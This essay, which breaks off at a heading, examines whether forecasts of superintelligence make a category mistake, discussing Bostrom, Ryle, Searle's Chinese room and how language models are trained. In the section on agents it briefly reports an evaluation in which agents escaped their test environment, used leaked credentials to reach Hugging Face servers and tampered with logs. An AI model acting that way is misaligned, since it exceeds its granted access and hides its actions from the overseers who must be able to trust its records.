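# Does superintelligence presuppose intelligence? The category-error objection to forecasts that AI will surpass human minds

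## What superintelligence means and why people expect it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually artificial, that would far outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work. Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it soon, but some of their critics think it cannot come from AI, however much the machines improve. These critics argue that the machines are not intelligent in the first place, because they imitate the products of thought, and more imitation will never produce a mind.

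On September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and said he hoped other countries would do the same. He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces Trump's wish for a new name to July 2025, when he said of AI that "it's not artificial, it's genius". A week after the UN speech, Trump issued an executive order adopting the new name, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

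In his order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", Trump claimed that today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes both this claim and the order's definition of the new term, which covers whatever federal law already counted as artificial intelligence. That is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set, including a streaming service's film recommender. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

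Some objectors thought the name premature. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who did not object to the idea of a superintelligent machine, said that Congress would keep the term for a language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", Giella reports. Eric Sammons (2026) did object to the idea. In *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, published in a Catholic magazine, Sammons argued that AI can mimic human intelligence remarkably well, but that it has "not true intelligence, but simulated intelligence", which is "categorically different" from the human kind. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, similarly complained that people who talk about AI already stress the intelligence too much and the artifice too little.

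Trump and Sammons both take "artificial" to mean "not real", but they disagree about whether the label fits. The word can also describe a real thing, as it does in "artificial light", though not in "artificial flowers". We can't tell from either the old name or the new one whether machine intelligence is more like the light or the flowers.

The answer affects more than vocabulary. In the same speech, Trump rejected international control of AI, shortly after leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). If talk of machine intelligence is confused, the promises and warnings about AI may be confused too. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) concludes that the industry's hype and the panic over "rogue synthetic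 minds" both rest on "broken metaphors".

### Bostrom's definition

The word had a technical meaning long before Trump used it. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in ...". Erler and Müller (2025) quote this definition in *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to enhance human thinking.

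In Bostrom's definition, "greatly" excludes a system only slightly better than a good professional, and "virtually all domains" excludes machines that already outperform everyone in a single domain. Bostrom calls these domain-specific superintelligence. Erler and Müller give as examples Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi better than any person. Bostrom's earlier definition, from 1997, shows how broad the range should be by including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It is reproduced in Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Under that definition, a machine that proved theorems brilliantly but misread everyone it dealt with would not be superintelligent.

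Bostrom deliberately left open how a superintelligence would work. A program on ordinary chips could qualify, and so could a computer simulation of a scanned human brain. He also left open whether it would have qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what pain feels like. He grants that consciousness might matter greatly for some questions, especially moral ones, but his book is about the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

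A critic can still object to the word "intellect". If no machine has one, no machine meets the definition, however well it performs. The 1997 wording was easier to object to, because it required something "much smarter than the best human brains", and a critic can deny that a machine is smart at all. By 2014 Bostrom was comparing performance, which one can judge by results. Given that comparison and the two disclaimers, "intellect" seems to mean little more than whatever produces the performance, and the forecast is hardest to dismiss on that reading.

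### The surpassing argument

Erler and Müller remark that people typically explain superintelligence by starting from general human intelligence and adding "more of the same". The usual case for expecting it has the same shape. Call it the surpassing argument:

1. AI systems already have some intelligence.
2. Their intelligence is rising.
3. Nothing fixes a ceiling at the human level.
4. So AI will come to exceed human minds.

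Premise 3 has considerable support. The human level is what evolution happened to produce in one species, whose brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts. Machines have already surpassed that level in chess and Go. The Alignment Forum entry also lists advantages that a general-purpose AI would have over a person: it could move to better hardware, edit its own code, copy itself, and pass skills directly from one copy to another. These are reasons to think that a machine at the human level would go on to surpass it, but they do little to show that a machine will reach that level.

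The item about code suggests recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI, and some forecasters rely mainly on this idea. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubts that people could control such a process if it ran without constraint. He has the same doubt about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella). That figure presupposes that intelligence comes in amounts that can be multiplied.

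The conclusion does not follow from the three premises as they stand, because a quantity can rise forever without crossing a given line. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, and so on always rises but never reaches 1. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to mean that intelligence will keep rising by steps that do not shrink toward zero, and premise 3 has to rule out any ceiling at or below the human level.

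The category-error objection comes earlier, at premise 1. Its proponents hold that calling a machine intelligent is a category mistake, a confusion about what type of thing could be intelligent. This is a stronger charge than saying that machine intelligence has been exaggerated. Someone who calls today's systems slightly intelligent, or intelligent in patches, has accepted premise 1 and is arguing about premise 2. If the objectors are right, there is no machine intelligence that could rise, as premise 2 claims, and it makes no sense to speak of it exceeding human intelligence. The objection leaves open how much better machines might become at particular tasks.

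### How developers make language models and agents

Sammons appeals to what AI is doing "under the hood", so it matters how the systems work. The systems in dispute are mostly language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further in other ways.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers begin by cutting an enormous collection of writing and computer code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. The training program checks which token did come next and computes a penalty:

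penalty = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris". The penalty (with natural logarithms) is about 0.1 if the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody types in rules of grammar or facts of geography. The weights store what they do because it helped with prediction. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again.

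After this stage, a model does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it on sample conversations and then on feedback. They ask people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often train a second network to predict those choices and use its scores to adjust the first, so that answers like the preferred ones become more probable. This makes the model more useful, but also better at pleasing judges, who sometimes prefer wrong answers.

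Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, often with pages of working, and the training program raises the probability of the steps in the successful attempts. Training on text penalizes the model according to how far it was from what a writer wrote, whereas a correct answer on these tasks earns full marks even if the attempt is unlike anything a person would write.

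Sinha describes a language model as a "probabilistic text-prediction engine" that produces the "most statistically plausible" sequence of tokens. The first phrase still describes how the model works, since it outputs a probability for each possible next token at every stage. The second is misleading if it suggests the most plausible continuation of ordinary human text, because training on feedback and checkable tasks has shifted the probabilities away from those of such text.

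A language model by itself only puts out text. To turn it into an agent, developers run it in a loop with tools:

1. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools, for example a web search or a command line.
2. It puts out a command for one of the tools.
3. An ordinary program carries out the command and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
4. The model runs again on the longer text, and so on until it puts out a final answer or someone stops it.

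An agent fixing a bug might open a file, run the tests, get an error message, change a line and run the tests again. Agents also do things nobody asked for. Sinha recounts an evaluation in which agents got past the barriers around their test environment, used leaked credentials to reach the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tampered with the logs. Sinha accepts that this happened but objects to the talk of "rogue agency" that followed.

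### Capability, intelligence, understanding, consciousness

Sinha notes that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called "intelligence" a "suitcase word" because people pack so many different mental processes into it. Much of the argument over superintelligence goes wrong because people use the word to mean different processes.

A system's capability is what it can reliably do, whether or not it thinks or understands. For example, people can agree that Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion even if they disagree about whether machines can have minds.

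Intelligence usually means something broader, the ability to do well at many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Someone who hears the rules of a new card game and plays it passably by the end of the evening shows intelligence. Deep Blue was strong at chess but had no such ability. Many forecasters would count a machine as intelligent if its capabilities were broad enough and carried over to new problems, but many critics would require something more.

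They generally want understanding, the disputed further quality that performance supposedly expresses or lacks. Two pupils might both give the right area for a triangle, though one has only memorised "half the base times the height" and the other can also explain where the half comes from. An exam that asks only for areas would not reveal this difference. Sinha denies that language models have understanding in roughly this sense, writing that they have "no concept of truth", and points out that a model produces true and fabricated statements by the same operation. That alone is weak evidence, because a person's memory presumably also produces right and wrong dates by one process, and nobody infers from this that people have no concept of truth.

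Consciousness means having any experiences at all. Nearly everyone would say a hungry newborn is conscious, though it can do almost nothing. People bring consciousness into the argument by accident as often as on purpose. Sinha dislikes the word "hallucination" for a model's false statements because it suggests that the model is conscious. That complaint may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the model can do a physicist's work.

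The meaning of premise 1 depends on whether it attributes capability, consciousness or intelligence to AI systems. No one disputes that they have some capability. The claim that they have some consciousness is much bolder, and Bostrom's definition does not depend on it. People mainly disagree about intelligence, and largely about whether anything can have it without understanding. A forecaster who uses "intelligence" to mean broad capability takes premise 1 as an observation about existing machines. Sammons, who holds that simulated intelligence is not true intelligence, cannot accept the premise even as a modest starting point.

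## The claim that calling a machine intelligent is a category mistake

Critics who call machine intelligence a category error take the idea from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) imagined a foreigner on a first visit to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University, Ryle wrote, is "just the way in which all that he has already seen is organized". The visitor makes what Ryle called a category mistake by putting the University in the same category as the colleges.

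He also described a child who watches the battalions and squadrons of an army division march past, then asks when the division will appear. In another of his examples, a newcomer to cricket can see who bowls and who bats, but can't see whose job it is to supply the team spirit.

A category mistake differs from an ordinary falsehood. Someone who thinks that Oxford has two hundred colleges can discover the error by counting them, but counting won't help someone who thinks that the University stands next door to one of them. Magidor (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Category Mistakes*, points out that "The number two is blue" is odd in a way that "2 + 2 = 5" is not. A child who writes that 2 + 2 = 5 needs to redo the sum, while one who thinks that two is blue hasn't grasped what a number is. Ryle thought such sentences nonsensical, and so neither true nor false, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia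 of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*. Whether they are simply false is still disputed, according to the same encyclopedia's *Notes to Category Mistakes*.

On either view, the charge is serious for anyone who expects superintelligence. If "this machine is intelligent" is the same kind of mistake as "this number is blue", then making a machine larger brings it no closer to being intelligent, just as a large number is no closer to being blue than a small one.

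### The objection, premise by premise

The fullest short statement of the objection is Oxford University Press' *Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on the publisher's blog. Oxford University Press (2024) listed it beside the cover of *Human Flourishing in a Technological World* (2023), a theological book that Jens Zimmermann edited, so Zimmermann is probably the author. The essayist holds that attributing thought or understanding to a program is "simply a category mistake", and that "no amount of computing power can jump the ontological barrier" between code and intelligence. An ontological barrier is one between different kinds of being. Put in steps, the argument is:

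1. Only things of a certain kind, K, can be intelligent.
2. Computer programs are not of kind K, and more computing power doesn't change that.
3. "Super" marks a high degree of intelligence, and nothing can have a high degree of a property that it is the wrong kind of thing to have.
4. So no increase in computing power will produce a superintelligence.

In describing kind K, the essayist says that intelligence is an intuitive grasp of meaningful relations in the world, and that it depends on having a body and thinking in a language. The essayist adopts the summary of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who called it "knowing one's way around in the world". The essayist concludes that algorithms have no intelligence because they have no body and no world.

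The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premise about "super" is plausible if the word works like "very", since nothing can be very blue unless it can be blue. But Bostrom uses "super" to describe performance, so a forecaster who follows him can accept the essayist's whole account of intelligence and still expect machines to outperform people at nearly all mental work. The essayist leaves room for this, conceding that faster and more complex computation may be dangerous, though not because it is intelligent.

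The premise about programs is true but does little to support the argument. A program on its own is a list of instructions, and nobody thinks that a list knows its way around. The candidate for intelligence is a running system, which may have cameras, wheels or hands. The essayist's own example of narrow AI, the self-driving car, has a body of sorts and roads to find its way along. The essayist would presumably answer that the car experiences nothing, but then the argument depends on consciousness rather than on having a body.

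The argument depends mostly on the premise that only things of kind K can be intelligent. The essayist supports this premise partly with history, saying that before modern times the Latin *intellectus* and the Greek *nous* and *logos* had to do with the human mind's share in a spiritual order that ran through all of reality. That history may be right, but a word's origins don't settle what it can sensibly apply to now. For example, "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but physicists can talk of splitting atoms without confusion.

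The essayist also argues that we can imagine computers with human understanding only if we redefine understanding in functionalist terms. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. The essayist partly blames the mathematician Alan Turing for the redefinition, claiming that he reduced intelligence to mathematical problem solving. That is a little unfair, because the test Turing proposed in 1950 was a conversation, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

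Functionalism has been the most widely accepted view in the philosophy of mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It may still be wrong, but then the many philosophers who accept it would hold a false theory of the mind rather than a nonsensical one.

Ryle didn't call something a category mistake just because he had a rival theory. He tried to derive absurdities from it. For example, a shopper may report buying a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but can't list a pair of gloves as a third purchase. Ryle's main target was the idea that a person consists of a mind and a body, side by side, and he needed most of a chapter to make that look equally absurd. Since an absurdity can take this much work to expose, we can't dismiss the critics merely because "this program is intelligent" sounds like good English. But they still have to derive an absurdity from the claim, and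 the essayist instead offers an account of intelligence that functionalists understand and reject.

*The Myth of Artificial Intelligence and Why It Persists* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2023) also argues from the body, but concludes more boldly that digital technology can never equal or exceed the mental powers of "rational human animals", even in principle. If "powers" means what people can get done, this is a prediction, and a good enough machine would refute it. If it means something that no performance could show, this brings us back to kind K.

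### Better equipment

A milder objection accepts that machines can be intelligent and disputes only the word "super". In a paper on the word, Jennings accuses AI researchers of pointing to faster hardware, larger scale and self-improvement, then speaking as though these amounted to a new kind of mind. Jennings thinks they have described "super-equipped intelligence", meaning the same mental operations performed faster and with better resources.

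This rests on a theory in which Jennings defines intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, which roughly means making sense of conflicting or incomplete information with limited means. According to the theory, there are exactly eight ways to do this, and a mind that used all eight as well as possible would have reached a ceiling. More computing power would change the results it could reach, but not the operations it used to reach them.

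Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence, and whether any of this counts against him depends on the form. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or institution in many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps in the way people are smarter than chimpanzees.

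Jennings's point is true of speed and collective superintelligence, but it is not an objection to them, because Bostrom never claimed that they would need new operations. Speed alone could matter a great deal. A researcher who thought ten thousand times faster than a person would do a thousand years of thinking in about five weeks.

The eight operations would matter for the quality form, but they prove less than Jennings needs. Presumably a chimpanzee also has to make sense of conflicting information with limited means. If it uses all eight operations, then two minds can share them and still differ as much as chimpanzees and people do, and another mind could surpass ours by as much. If it uses only some of them, our ancestors acquired the rest, and Jennings has to show that there is nothing left to acquire. Jennings's only evidence for that is the list itself, so the argument depends on the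 list being complete.

It also isn't clear that anyone has made a category mistake. "Vastly smarter than any person" may be an exaggeration or a false prediction, but it isn't like "two is blue". The distinction is more useful for deciding what to prepare for. Jennings would have people prepare for familiar malfunctions that happen very fast and affect a whole civilisation, and worry less about a mind they can't comprehend.

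### Flying, swimming and thinking

If only living, speaking creatures can be intelligent, then much ordinary speech is confused, so we should look at how people extend words like "intelligent" to other things.

In a 1984 talk, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed the question of whether machines can think as about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers say quite literally that aeroplanes fly, even though they don't flap their wings, but they don't say that submarines swim. Russian uses the same verb for fish, bathers and ships. An English speaker and a Russian speaker may disagree about whether a submarine swims, but they can agree about how deep and how fast it goes.

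Forecasters like to quote Dijkstra's remark, but he disapproved of talk about thinking machines. The linguist Bender (2025) quotes his 1985 complaint that people who talk about machines in human terms also come to talk about people in mechanical terms. The Oxford University Press essayist has much the same fear.

A critic can reply that flying and swimming are ways of getting about, so only getting there matters. Other words require more than the visible result. For example, two actors who exchange wedding vows on stage, word for word, are not married. Calculating seems more like flying, since a pocket calculator that shows 56 for 7 × 8 has done the multiplication. The example of the aeroplane proves that some words for things animals do can extend to machines without confusion, but not that "intelligent" is one of them.

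Octopuses are a problem for the essayist's account of kind K, the things that can be called intelligent. Biologists call octopuses intelligent because they open jars, learn their way through mazes and escape from tanks, but octopuses have no language. If intelligence requires thinking in a language, these biologists have made a category mistake, and so has anyone who calls a baby intelligent. The essayist could drop the language requirement and still require a body, but people also call a company clever for leaving a market early, and a company has no body.

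The usual answer is that calling a company clever is shorthand for calling its staff clever. That is plausible, because a company is people organised in a certain way, much as Ryle's University is an organisation of colleges. The same answer is less plausible for a machine and its builders. None of the engineers who built Deep Blue could have beaten Kasparov, so their skill at chess can't explain its moves.

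In the 1950 paper that introduced his test, Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, but predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People do speak that way now, but others still contradict them. In spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), Norman Lewis complains that writers unthinkingly apply "thinks", "reasons" and "learns" to machines. Lewis doesn't mind someone saying that a computer "doesn't like" a file, but objects when people forget that this is a metaphor and draw conclusions from it. Lewis would rather call a hallucination an "unsupported output", and a machine's goals the "success conditions" that engineers set for it.

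Lewis is right that usage proves nothing about the machines, but this applies to older usage too. If everyone started calling the number two blue, arithmetic would not change. Lewis emphasizes that the founders of AI research, in their 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, wrote of machines that would "simulate" intelligence. But they also hoped for machines that would solve problems then reserved for humans and would improve themselves, and a machine that really improved itself would have done more than simulate an improvement. A worker can also follow instructions and still work independently, as a plumber does, so Lewis is wrong to see a contradiction in a newspaper's description of agents that work "independently based on human instructions".

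Ryle would have expected some of this stretching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that most words change their logical type from one context to another while their senses remain related. Tides rise and hopes rise, but it would be a confusion to count these as two examples of the same movement. "Intelligent" may likewise make sense for octopuses, companies and programs, but allow different inferences in each case. It would be a mistake to assume that an inference that holds in one case also holds in another, for instance that a program which plans well must be disappointed when its plan fails.

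### Whether Ryle is on the critics' side

Ryle gave a long chapter of his book to intelligence, and it offers little support to the critics who borrow his term "category mistake." He was attacking what he called the dogma of the ghost in the machine, which holds that every clever act is clever only because of a hidden mental act behind it.

Ryle's main argument against this is a regress. Suppose an action is intelligent only if intelligent thinking came first and steered it. People can also think well or badly, so that thinking would need earlier thinking to steer it, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin. Some actions must therefore be intelligent in their own right, because of how the person carries them out. Ryle wrote that what distinguishes sensible from silly operations is "not their parentage but their procedure". When a clown trips on purpose, the children admire the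 tumbling they see, not a second performance inside the clown's head.

A critic who has watched a machine do everything well, and then asks where the intelligence is, may be making the same mistake as Gilbert Ryle's visitor, who sees all the colleges and then asks where the university is.

Ryle doesn't count every good performance as intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but he points out that we call neither intelligent. We reserve the word for the people responsible for those performances. A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has given the premises, but nobody calls the parrot logical. For Ryle, intelligent people apply standards as well as meeting them. They are ready to notice and correct their slips, repeat and improve on what worked, and learn from the example of others.

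One performance is seldom enough to show this. Ryle describes a soldier who hits the bull's-eye. If he hit it through skill, his shots will land near it again when the wind rises or the target moves, and he can tell the next man how to adjust his aim. A drunk chess player makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan, but the spectators attribute it to luck because most of his other moves break the rules and he couldn't explain what the threat had been. In both cases, the evidence concerns what the person could and would do in other circumstances, and an onlooker can gather it.

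We can apply Ryle's criteria to a machine. A program that had only stored its answers would fail as soon as the problem changed, like a trained seal asked for a new trick. An AI agent fixing a bug meets at least part of Ryle's standard, since it detects and corrects its own errors. It does less well on learning. For Ryle, habits are copies of earlier performances, whereas in intelligent practice each performance alters the next and "the agent is still learning". Developers normally leave a language model's weights fixed after release, so it starts each job without what it learned on the last one, unless it has kept notes or the developers have trained it again.

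Ryle gives critics some support. He was writing about people and set no test for machines, and he thought it absurd to suggest that we could never tell a man from a robot. Nor did he believe that intelligence is simply a kind of behaviour, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects the common description of him as a behaviourist in that sense. But he gives no support to the idea that a machine could not be intelligent however well it performed. If a machine had all the abilities that he looked for in the soldier, it is hard to see what he could have said it lacked.

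### Three other objections

People often confuse the category claim with the claims that computation cannot produce understanding, that current methods can improve only so far, and that nobody can measure intelligence. Different evidence would count against each of these four claims.

| Claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| Calling a machine intelligent is a category mistake | No feat by a machine. An argument about the concept might, such as a clear case of something intelligent that is not of kind K |
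| Computation cannot produce understanding | Tests of explanation and use, if understanding consists in those. Perhaps nothing, if it is a private experience |
| Current methods have a ceiling | A system made by those methods that gets past the stated ceiling |
| Nobody can measure intelligence | A score that predicts success at tasks unlike the ones used to work it out |

One can hold one of these without the others. Haselager, in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, credits AI systems with high levels of certain types of intelligence, including reasoning and learning, but denies that they have any understanding or feeling. If the category claim were right, crediting them with intelligence would be nonsense.

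The Oxford University Press essayist treats the computer scientist Erik Larson as an ally. But according to *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Larson argues that researchers have pursued practical applications and neglected the hard work that general machine intelligence would need, so they have no clear path to it. This is an objection to current methods and gives no reason to think that better ones would fail.

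No feat by a machine could refute the category claim. Some people count this against the claim, but it isn't a flaw in itself, because no discovery could refute "no number is blue" either. It does mean that a machine's mistakes are as irrelevant as its successes, so a critic who makes the category claim can't cite an invented footnote or a wrong sum as evidence for it. Such mistakes would be evidence of a limit on what machines can do, if the critic said where the limit was. "Language models can't go much further" is too vague to be wrong, whereas "No language model will ever run a shop at a profit for a year" is specific enough that it could soon turn out false.

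Someone who says that intelligence has no scale can't claim either that machines will surpass us on one or that they are still far below us. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related complaint that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. If so, the question of how intelligent AI is in general has no answer, though we could still ask what a particular system can do.

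The claim about understanding is the hardest to test, because people disagree about what understanding is. An examiner can check whether a pupil can explain a formula and not just recite it. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could pass every such check and still understand nothing.

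## Whether computation could ever amount to understanding

Anyone who calls machine intelligence a category mistake needs to explain why programs are the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent. Searle gave the best-known argument. Other critics appeal to living bodies, the unpredictability of the world, or a mathematical proof about learning. If correct, some of these arguments would limit what machines can do, while others would restrict only the words we may use to describe their performance, without affecting any forecast of it.

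### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to using computers as tools to study the mind. He discussed a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. Most people asked whether the man ate the hamburger say no, although this is not stated in the story. Schank's program could answer such questions too, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

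Searle imagined doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him two batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in the other by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
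4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program, and the symbols he hands back the answers.
5. In time he follows the rules so well, and they write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

He also answers questions about English stories. The two sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. A program sorts symbols by their form (syntax), and he held that form alone never gives them meaning (semantics).

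Understanding here requires intentionality, the feature of mental states that makes them about something. When Searle reads the English word "hamburger", he thinks of hamburgers, but in the Chinese room he knows only that one squiggle follows another.

Searle's argument rules out less than people often suppose. He thought it obvious that machines can think, because our brains are machines, and he thought only research could settle whether other materials might do what brains do. He denied that a machine could understand just by running a program. He pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, and he thought minds depend on their biology in the same way.

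Defenders of strong AI answered that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. They said the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

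That reply assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does. But a brain can understand English even though none of its neurons does, so we can't infer what a system understands from what its parts understand. A defender can say that the man, once he has memorised everything, hosts two systems, much as one computer can run two programs, and that when he says he doesn't understand Chinese, he describes only the English one. Searle considered this and objected that the supposed Chinese system knows nothing about restaurants, and that its defenders have no evidence of understanding except its answers. He added that if processing information were enough, his stomach would understand things, but a stomach can't answer questions about a story.

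I think neither side wins this exchange outright. Searle describes the Chinese system from the man's point of view, his opponents judge it by its answers, and the dispute is over which of these to trust. The point about neurons blocks Searle's inference, but it doesn't prove that the system understands.

His example also depends on picturing the work as something a man could do at a desk. Running a language model with 100 billion weights by hand would take about 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation a second, without sleep, he would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Intuitions about a process that long are hard to trust, though Searle would say that size is irrelevant, since he allowed "any formal program you like". *The Mind in the Machine*, an essay on a personal website, suggests that the feeling of understanding may be a simple summary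 that some part of the mind makes of complicated processing. This is speculation, but if it is right, the man's failure to feel that he understands Chinese is weak evidence about the rest of the system.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, make a related objection without the locked room. They start from the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to be about things in the world. People ground their words partly by seeing and handling things. A language model, they argue, avoids the problem by using text that people have already grounded. They compare two sets of claims. For a person in situation *h*, P_human(*h*) contains the claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(*h*) contains the claims that a user reads into the model's output. The output is sound if

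P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that every claim in the first set is also in the second. Any claim that isn't is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

This notation makes the comparison exact, but it doesn't prove that models lack understanding. Floridi and colleagues give people a direct link to the world, give the model none, and leave it to the user to give the output meaning, so they assume most of what a defender of machine understanding would deny. Their scheme also fits agents badly, because an agent that runs a test and reads the result finds out something that nobody had written down. And their standard is a poor one for judging superintelligence, because they would have to count a machine's true conclusion as a hallucination if it was beyond even an ideally informed person.

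Philosophers still raise Searle's Chinese room objection. When a 2026 paper argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth, had already arrived, Ali Hasan complained in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that it hadn't answered the objection. But Searle stipulated from the start that the man in the room gives perfect answers. If Searle was right, a machine could answer every question as well as a native speaker and still understand nothing, so nobody can use his example to predict that a machine will fail at anything.

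### Whether a computer computes without us

Searle's second argument comes closer to showing that talk of machine thought is confused, not merely false. He used it against Bostrom in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a 2014 review in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that when a person adds 2 and 2, the computation is real whatever anyone else thinks, but in a pocket calculator there are only changes in electrical states, which count as addition because people interpret them that way. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence*, a 2017 blog post, quotes the passage and calls the argument a semantic quibble.

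Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, sets out the fuller version from Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Turing defined computation as operations on symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
2. Anyone who opens a computer will find voltages and no 0s or 1s. The voltages are symbols only because someone treats them as symbols.
3. So whether a device computes depends on an observer.
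4. Whether a mental state means something doesn't depend on an observer.
5. So computation can't be enough for meaning.

Searle concluded that the claim "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, and so isn't even false. Ryle made much the same charge against his opponents.

Preston objects to the step from "not a property in physics" to "dependent on an observer". Physicists have no special term for pumping, but a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone regards it as a pump. A chair that nobody has ever sat on is still a chair. Preston does accept one part of the argument, that the designers of a computer must at some point have decided which electrical states stand for 0 and which for 1, and could have chosen the other way round. Once they have chosen, it is an objective fact that the device is a computer and that it computes one thing and not another. Preston compares this to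 currency, which is money because a central bank once made it so.

What a circuit computes depends on what its designers choose its voltages to stand for. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high when both input voltages are high, and low otherwise. The circuit computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if high stands for 0. Relabelling the voltages doesn't change what the circuit physically does, so if it controls a robot's arm, the arm moves exactly as before. Searle's argument therefore puts no limit on what a machine can get done, because that depends on the voltages and not on what they stand for.

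Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that many properties are relational. Whether something is food, for example, depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, though sand is never food for anyone. Searle answered that information depends on conscious minds, whether it exists in conscious thought or in things like books and computers. Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think or know, but found it more pressing that artifacts "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform us at more and more tasks.

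In the same review Searle compared the brain to the heart. An artificial heart pumps blood even though it has no muscle tissue, but a computer model of a heart does not. An artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not just simulate them. The blog post sensibly replies that the open question is how much of the brain's biochemistry those powers require, and that calling computation observer-relative doesn't answer it. The answer may also differ from one power to another. A simulated chess player, for example, makes real chess moves and can win real games. Consciousness may be more like pumping blood, but most of the intellectual work that forecasters care about seems more like playing chess.

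Searle granted that the right behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody need care whether a computer that flies an aeroplane is conscious. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes this concession along with Searle's claim that an unconscious machine could have no real motives. Hauser, in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, argues that the case for calling a calculator a thinker is stronger than people suppose. The philosopher William Rapaport replied that it does think in a weak and unexciting sense, but not in a strong one; its output is the same either way.

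### Bodies and living things

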